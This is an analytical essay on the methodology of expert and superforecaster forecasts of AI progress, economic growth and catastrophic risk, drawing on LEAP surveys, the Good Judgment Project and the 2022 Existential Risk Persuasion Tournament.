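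The two models assume very different AI, but this explains only part of the gap between their results, so the comparison supports Cunningham less than it first appears to. Acemoglu adds up the savings task by task. If AI affected every task instead of 4.6% of them, with the same savings on each, productivity would rise by about 15% over the decade, or 1.4% a year. Better AI would probably also save more on each task, which would close part of the remaining gap. The rest comes from the models' economic assumptions. In Korinek and Suh's model, growth accelerates because plentiful machines replace scarce workers, while Acemoglu counts only the savings on existing tasks.

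Cunningham and the survey team may both be right about the people they studied. Few of the surveyed economists expect growth near 18%, and the team capped growth at 10% in its pooled figures to keep a few extreme answers from dominating them. The published estimates, by contrast, include those extremes.

Everyone who enters the same numbers into a model gets the same result, so any disagreement is about the inputs and equations. A model's result also need not be anyone's forecast. The highest growth estimate on Cunningham's list, 30% a year, comes from a model by the research group Epoch AI. Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, said he did not personally expect such growth in the United States over the next ten years, partly because the model might be wrong.

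### Two readings of rapid progress

Experts who assume the same scenario may still picture different AI, as Bouchard suspected of LEAP's panelists. The rapid progress scenario, for example, has no upper limit, so one economist may picture AI that barely meets the description while another pictures AI far beyond it. If the second economist forecasts more growth, the calculation counts the difference as a disagreement about economics.

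Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think it is small. The respondents' written explanations show that those who departed from the text mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics.

The forecasts leave it unclear whether experts given the same scenario pictured the same AI. About 23% of the economists expected economic growth of at least 5% in the late 2020s under rapid progress. In that scenario, their median forecast of labor force participation in 2050 was 46.6%, compared with 58% for the other economists. Among superforecasters, the medians were 30% and 59%, though only ten people were in the high-growth group. The high-growth forecasters may have a different theory of how AI affects the economy, or they may have pictured more powerful AI. Either would explain why they forecast both high growth and low participation.

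The forecasts for 2050 have a further problem because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. An economist who assumes rapid progress must still decide what happens in the following twenty years. One superforecaster's central forecast of participation in 2050 was 0%, because they expected artificial general intelligence to have replaced human workers by then. That is largely a belief about AI progress after 2030, but the calculation treats it as a belief about economic effects. This may help explain why disagreement within a scenario makes up 11.6% of the variance in participation forecasts for 2030 and 39.7% for 2050. The team's conclusion is therefore better supported for 2030 than for 2050.

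The organisers could reduce the ambiguity by describing AI in 2050 as well, or by asking respondents afterwards what they had pictured. For example, they could ask each economist what share of today's jobs AI could do in the scenario she pictured. If economists who gave similar shares still disagreed about growth, their disagreement would have to come from their views on economics.

### Can sceptics forecast a future they don't believe in?

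An expert who finds rapid progress absurd may not fully accept a scenario that assumes it, even when asked to. She might read that robots can repair plumbing in any home, doubt it, and forecast an economy much like today's. Her forecast would then reflect both the scenario and her doubts about it.

If economists who thought rapid progress unlikely often ignored the instruction to assume it, they should have forecast smaller effects from it than the others did. For the late 2020s, the median growth forecast under rapid progress was slightly higher among economists who gave it a below-average probability (3.5%) than among the rest (3.3%). For the late 2040s, the sceptics forecast lower growth (3.3% against 4.0%). But they also forecast slightly lower labour force participation in 2050 under rapid progress (54.3% against 56.0%), which means they expected a larger effect. The evidence is mixed,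 but on the whole the sceptics don't seem to have ignored the assumption.

However, the comparison could miss some reluctance to accept the scenario. Sceptics may give rapid progress a low probability because they read its description as more extreme than others do. That reading would raise their forecasts of its effects and hide any failure to accept the scenario. The comparison also can't detect a habit that both groups share. For example, Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently. A growth forecast of 3.5% looks high next to a chart on which growth has mostly been between 2% and 4%. Showing the chart to a random half of the respondents would test this.

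### What a scenario reveals and what it causes

A conditional forecast doesn't measure the effect of the condition. Rain is more likely when people are carrying umbrellas, but umbrellas don't cause rain. In the same way, an economist who learned that AI had progressed rapidly up to 2030 would also infer other things about the world, such as that no war had cut off the supply of chips.

Suppose an economist gives peaceful trade an 80% chance and a trade war 20%. Without rapid AI progress, she expects growth of 2.5% in peace and 1% in a trade war. Rapid progress would add half a percentage point in either case, but she thinks it has a 20% chance in peace and only a 5% chance in a trade war. If she learns that progress was rapid, she becomes 94% sure that trade was peaceful and forecasts growth of 2.9%. If she learns that it wasn't, she is only 77% sure and forecasts 2.2%. The forecasts differ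 by about three quarters of a point, but AI causes only half a point of that.

Karger and colleagues estimate how many jobs AI would eliminate by comparing economists' forecasts under two scenarios. The economists forecast that labor force participation in 2050 will be 59.2% under slow AI progress and 55.0% under rapid progress. For about 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, the 4.2-point difference comes to 11 million people, which the team rounds to 10 million. The team warns that worlds with rapid and slow progress probably differ in other ways too, so the figure doesn't isolate AI's effect.

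The Forecasting Research Institute's May and June 2026 survey of LEAP's experts on catastrophic risk also covered dates before 2100. The table gives the median probabilities of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Under rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two thirds of the risk of such a catastrophe this century to AI, compared with roughly 30% under slow progress. Experts still disagreed when given the same scenario, as they did about growth. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before anything so deadly happened.

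A scenario about AI in 2030 can also change experts' forecasts for earlier years. For another question in the same survey, the experts forecast the losses from cybercrime that Americans would report to the FBI. The medians for 2031 were $46 billion under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress, but the medians for 2026 already differed, at $25 billion and $31 billion. The state of AI in 2030 can't cause crime in 2026, so the experts presumably reasoned that if AI is going to be so capable by 2030, it must already be improving quickly, and criminals must already be using it.

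Rapid progress could make a catastrophe more likely, but it could also be a sign of another cause, such as an arms race between governments that neglect safety. The fivefold difference in risk by 2100 therefore doesn't mean that slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth. To estimate the effect of slowing down, the organisers would have to ask about an action instead of a scenario. They could ask how likely a catastrophe would be if governments agreed to limit the training of new models from 2027, and how likely it would be if they didn't try. Even then, experts might take the agreement as a sign that governments were cooperating in other ways, unless the organisers told them to hold everything else fixed.

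## Do forecasting tournaments give better calibrated forecasts of AI?

Tournaments have made forecasts of world politics more accurate, but most participants who forecast AI progress underestimated it. No study has tested whether the same people would have done better or worse in an ordinary survey.

A tournament differs from a survey in several ways. The organisers word each question precisely enough that everyone can later agree on the answer. Participants give numbers, revise them when news arrives, and receive a score once the outcome is known. Some organisers also train participants, put them in teams and combine their answers with a formula. Any of these might improve a forecast, so the most useful studies vary each one separately.

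### What the Good Judgment Project tested

In 2011 IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started a contest between five university research groups to forecast events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The winning group, the Good Judgment Project, also ran experiments on its own volunteers. In the first year, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned 1,593 of them to work alone, to work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, or to work in teams of up to 25. The same experiment also compared scenario training with probability training, which taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence.

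The table shows some of the first year's average Brier scores, on the original scale from 0 (perfect) to 2.

| | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Team, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Team, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Training lowered the error of people who worked alone by 9% in the first week and 6% in the last. Working in teams made little difference at first but lowered the error of untrained people by 29% in the last week, after members had time to share news and argue. Participants chose which questions to answer, but both effects held when the researchers adjusted for question difficulty. Team members also had lessons in how to criticise each other constructively, and those lessons may account for some of the team effect.

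Calibration is only one of three parts of the average Brier score:

score = calibration error − resolution + variability.

Variability depends on the events, not the forecaster. Resolution measures how well a forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't. Training improved calibration in both years. Working in teams improved resolution in both years but calibration only in the second. All groups remained somewhat overconfident, partly because people didn't revise their answers. When they gave 100% soon after a question opened, they were right about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% near its close.

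### Which gains came from choosing people

After the first year, the project put the top 2% of its forecasters, 60 people, in five elite teams. These were the original superforecasters. In the last week of the second year's questions, they averaged 0.07, while ordinary teams with training averaged 0.16.

The project chose the superforecasters for their scores, so that gap isn't an effect of the tournament format. Luck can't explain it either, because lucky forecasters would have fallen back towards the average in the second year, and the superforecasters didn't. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) found that cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness all predicted accuracy. But the project didn't randomly keep any top performers out of the elite teams, so we can't separate the effect of talent from that of able colleagues and a flattering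 label. Superforecasters also worked harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams.

*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) puts the gains from recruiting better forecasters, from training, and from teams or prediction markets at roughly 10% each. The largest gain, 35% over a simple average, came from the formula for combining forecasts. It gave some forecasters more weight than others, discounted old forecasts, and pushed the result away from 50%. One way to do the last step is to square the odds, which turns 70% into 84%. This helps when forecasters hold different evidence, because their average is then too close to 50%. If they all share a mistaken assumption, it makes the error larger. A group that gave 10% to something that then happened would have given it about 1% after squaring.

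The project's questions stayed open for 102 days on average, so its forecasters regularly learned how accurate they had been. People forecasting AI in 2050 don't get such feedback.

### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, applied the method to much longer-range questions. It had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, biological threats and other dangers. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for more debate, and everyone forecast again. The incentives rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

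Hadshar, who wrote up the AI timelines with the institute, gives these medians:

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| The same by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| The same by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |
| Year by which "advanced AI" is as likely as not | 2060 | 2046 |

"Advanced AI" meant one system that could pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioners, answer questions from many fields, solve programming interview problems and quickly learn an old Atari game. Only nine AI experts answered the question about advanced AI and five answered the one about Bostrom, so the medians could easily have been different with other experts.

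Nick Bostrom is a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence. Like LEAP's later metapredictions, a question about his verdict is easy to settle but mixes beliefs about AI with beliefs about the judge. Suppose a participant gives AGI by 2050 a 30% chance. She thinks Bostrom would affirm it in 80% of the futures where it exists and, by mistake, in 5% of the others. Her answer should be

0.30 × 80% + 0.70 × 5% = 27.5%.

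The two errors nearly cancel here, but they wouldn't for 2030 if she gave AGI only a 1% chance by then, because most of the probability she reported would come from the chance that Bostrom says yes too early.

### Four months of debate

The debate did little to bring the AI experts and superforecasters into agreement. The gap between their median probabilities of extinction caused by AI roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still eight times as high as the superforecasters', down from twelve. The superforecasters' median had fallen slightly, away from the experts'.

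Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they face little risk of embarrassment, as on questions that will take decades to settle. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run. The first finding would also appear if these people believed that AI is harmless now but will become dangerous later, which is a reasonable view.

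### One event under two names

After the tournament, the institute surveyed the participants again, this time without prizes. Two questions concerned the same event, a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by more than 15%. One called this "transformative AI" and set a deadline of 2070. The other described the growth without the label and set a deadline of 2100.

| | "Transformative AI" by 2070 | The same growth by 2100 |
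|---|---|---|
| 78 superforecasters | 3.8% | 3% |
| 58 experts of all kinds | 16% | 10% |
| 23 AI experts | 15% | 5% |

The later deadline allows thirty more years, so nobody should have given it a lower probability. If everyone had been consistent, the medians in the right-hand column could not be lower either, so at least some people, including superforecasters, must have contradicted themselves. They seem to have responded to the name more than to the definition, as support theory would predict, since "transformative AI" brings to mind one particular route to explosive growth. Wording evidently still affects people's forecasts after months in a tournament, though the superforecasters' medians differed the least.

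### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

An organiser can't pay forecasters in 2022 for accuracy about 2100, because the outcome isn't known yet. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying them for predicting one another instead. The organiser splits skilled forecasters into two teams that can't communicate, and rewards each person for being close to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to research the question honestly, each person's best guess at that team's median is their own best guess at the truth. In LEAP's metapredictions, by contrast, forecasters predict what a panel will say years later, when it has seen what happened.

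The method depends on that expectation. Three forecasters who want an easy prize could all write "0" and agree perfectly. To prevent this, the paper proposes including people whom everyone knows to be conscientious, so that a lazy answer probably won't match theirs.

Bias is harder to deal with. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance but expects the other team to say 2%. In a slightly simplified version of the paper's model, she picks the forecast f that minimises

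α(f − 20%)² + π(f − 2%)²,

where α is how much she cares about the truth and π is the size of the prize. The answer is a weighted average, so if both matter equally to her, she writes 11%. With a prize three times as important, she writes 6.5%. The paper argues that forecasters with good track records needn't expect such bias from each other. On AI, though, those records come mostly from geopolitics, and an AI researcher may have good reason to think that superforecasters will be too low.

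Private knowledge causes a similar problem. An employee who has seen an unreleased model does best by ignoring that knowledge if the other team doesn't have it. Large teams help when any of their members could find the information, but not when it is a company secret.

In June 2021, a study tested whether rewarding forecasters for closeness to a panel of superforecasters works as well as rewarding them for accuracy. It asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, for the end of the month. The researchers randomly promised them prizes for accuracy, for closeness to the panel, or by lottery. Rewarding closeness worked about as well as rewarding accuracy, and both beat the lottery. The median errors were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the panel group and −0.34 for the lottery group, in standard deviations from the lottery group's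 average, where lower is better.

Participants also gave ranges, and the accuracy prize did slightly better than reciprocal scoring on these. But the researchers graded the ranges by summing the squared distances of five percentiles from the outcome. A person does best on that measure by giving the same number for all five percentiles, so it penalises honest uncertainty. The experiment supports reciprocal scoring for central estimates of quantities a few weeks away, but doesn't establish how it affects calibration.

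### The first AI results

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the persuasion tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The table gives the average probabilities each group assigned in 2022 to what AI later achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
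| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. An earlier project by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, which Sarma and colleagues review, found much the same between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters from the company Hypermind underestimated progress on AI tests the most, and their forecasts were still too low in the second year, when those of machine-learning researchers had improved. Steinhardt and users of the forecasting website Metaculus were the best calibrated.

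Yet across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The superforecasters had expected less progress than the experts in both AI and green technology, which made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on green technology. For example, the experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters forecast $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50.

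Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing changes" and "the current trend continues". Taking the median of the forecasts helped a good deal, as it had in the Good Judgment Project, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. Accuracy on these questions gave little indication of who was right in the long run, since its correlation with people's estimates of existential risk was close to zero.

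### What LEAP's experts missed

The monthly LEAP panel began in 2025, so there has been less time to test its forecasts, but some have already proved wrong. Todd (2026) compared forecasts by superforecasters, researchers, company leaders and himself with about 18 months of actual progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The table combines his figures with those from Murphy and colleagues and the Forecasting Research Institute.

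| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of research-level maths | Median expert: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | Median expert: 60% chance by 2040 | Happened in 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Median expert: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
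| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work that AI assists | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, and people had solved one of them before 2025. OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis that November. A quarter of LEAP's experts had put the chance of such a result by 2040 below 30%, and another quarter had put it above 81%.

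The median expert's 60% gets a respectable score of 0.16 on the yes-or-no version of the Brier score. But the question was only about 2040, so the score doesn't reflect how early the event came. An expert who spread her 60% evenly over the fifteen years would have given the event about a 5% chance of happening by November 2026. Todd gave it 7% by the end of 2027 and calls his estimate "woefully off". He reports that the median forecast of more than 1,000 researchers in the December 2024 edition of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI was about 2054.

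LEAP was closer than the survey, but it also asked some months later, chose its experts differently, and counted AI that merely assisted. Any of these differences, rather than its format, could explain why.

### How well does Todd's comparison hold up?

Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and that AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were almost the only group that was too optimistic, "and only a little". He also says that two of his own formal forecasts were clear misses, both because they predicted progress that was too slow. Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so fast progress supports his argument, but most of his figures match their sources.

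The result for work needs a correction. LEAP's participants were shown a figure of 2% for the share of working hours assisted by generative AI, which came from an early draft of a study. A later version implies 4.1% for November 2024. People who answered 4% were predicting that the share would double. If the 5.7% belongs to the same series as the 4.1%, the share grew by about 40%, so they overestimated the growth. They underestimated the level because the figure supplied with the question was too low, which is a format effect.

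Todd also writes that AI had already reached the three-hour tasks that "most expected" for the end of 2026. Three hours was the public's median forecast. The experts' and superforecasters' medians were slightly higher than the result METR published in May, so on that evidence their forecasts were likely to prove too low, but AI had not yet exceeded them.

Todd's rule is that what the leaders predicted for six months ahead took between six and eighteen months. That is a delay of at most a year, but being off by the same factor of three on a five-year forecast could mean a delay of ten years. Leaders also choose which predictions to make in public, have products to sell, and rarely attach probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration.

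Not everyone underestimated everything. Most forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right.

### Why a few results prove so little

Questions with distant deadlines can mislead someone grading forecasts in late 2026. A question like "Will AI do this by 2040?" can resolve early only if the answer is yes. The LEAP questions that have resolved so far will therefore include many cases where AI was faster than people expected, but none where it will turn out to be slower. Forecasts for a date that has already passed, such as the end of 2025, don't have this problem.

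AI results also tend to be correlated. Suppose there is a 20% chance of fast progress, in which case AI passes all of twenty tests, and that otherwise it passes none. A forecaster who gives AI a 20% chance of passing each test is perfectly calibrated. But a grader who expects four passes will see either zero or twenty, and will judge her badly wrong in both cases.

Statisticians express this as an effective number of questions. If n outcomes have a correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information about a forecaster's average error as

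n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With twenty questions and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.9. Adding more questions of the same kind never brings it above 2. According to *The forecasting proficiency test*, it takes on the order of 100 separate questions to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones.

The persuasion tournament's four AI outcomes show how much this matters. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probability for all four together would be

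0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.003%,

and the experts' would be about 0.2%, so the results would favour the experts by 65 to 1. If instead the four rise and fall together, the joint probability is simply that of the least likely one, 2.3% against 8.6%. The results then favour the experts by less than 4 to 1. The truth is probably closer to the second figure, because the same improvements in language models lay behind all four.

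Formats are also hard to compare because their measured accuracy depends on how fast AI progressed. Progress after 2024 was faster than the older trend, so forecasts from both surveys and tournaments were too slow. If progress had stalled, both might have looked too optimistic. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most counts, but its authors already expected very rapid progress before they wrote it, so the format may not explain the error.

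### Format, people or base rates?

Superforecasters gave the four AI outcomes 9.7%, while experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups answered the same questions in the same tournament, so the format can't explain the difference. It must come from the people, perhaps from how much they knew about AI. The difference doesn't seem to be fixed. Among participants who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the technological Richter scale in both 2025 and 2026, superforecasters raised their average by 0.39 levels and experts by 0.20. By spring 2026, the superforecasters' median date for AGI was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'.

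Superforecasters may have started too low because they rely on base rates. Probability training in the Good Judgment Project taught forecasters to compare an event with similar past ones, and those who did so tended to be more accurate. This approach fails when something unusual happens. One question asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian or officer by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began near the base rate of 20% and lowered their forecasts as quiet months passed. Then a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer, and trained teams ended with a worse score (1.44) than untrained people working alone (1.31). Despite losses like this one, the method did better on average.

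With AI, the difficulty is choosing the base rate. One team in the persuasion tournament reported that members with early dates projected the trend of the last year or two, while members with late dates relied on a longer history, some 75 years of optimistic predictions that had failed. Todd had a similar choice in early 2025, when it wasn't clear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. He often put his forecasts halfway between the two trends. This was sensible under uncertainty, but the forecasts were too low. He also misjudged the shape of the curve. When a score doubles at a steady rate, it takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, so early progress looks deceptively small.

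Base rates can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers in the 2024 survey probably had little or no forecasting training, and their forecasts for mathematics were also far too late. Perhaps nobody in 2024 had the evidence needed to make a better forecast.

### A comparison that could separate them

Organisers could recruit AI experts and superforecasters and randomly divide each group in two. Half would fill in a short survey without prizes, and the others would enter a tournament with scores, teams and the chance to revise their forecasts. Within each half, some would see a chart of the last two years of progress and others a history of AI predictions since the 1950s. All eight resulting groups would answer the same questions. If the same kind of forecaster gave different answers in the survey and the tournament, the difference would be an effect of format. Comparing forecasters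 who saw the chart with those who saw the history would show how much the choice of base rate matters.

The study would need about 200 people. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, researchers need about 16 × (25/10)² = 100 people on each side of a comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference. They could test every factor with eight groups of 25, because each comparison uses all 200 people. LEAP already has 339 experts, though fewer superforecasters.

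These figures describe what the forecasters predicted, which the organisers could compare immediately. To measure calibration, they would need many questions with fixed dates, about chips, robots, revenue, regulation and scientific uses as well as test scores, repeated over several years to include slow periods. To find out whether tournaments help because of scoring, teamwork or revision, they would also have to vary each separately, as the Good Judgment Project did with training and teams.

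Organisers can't randomly assign people to be AI experts, but they could give a randomly chosen half of the superforecasters a month of instruction from AI researchers and regular use of the newest models. If that half's forecasts then matched the experts', knowledge of AI would explain the gap between superforecasters and experts.
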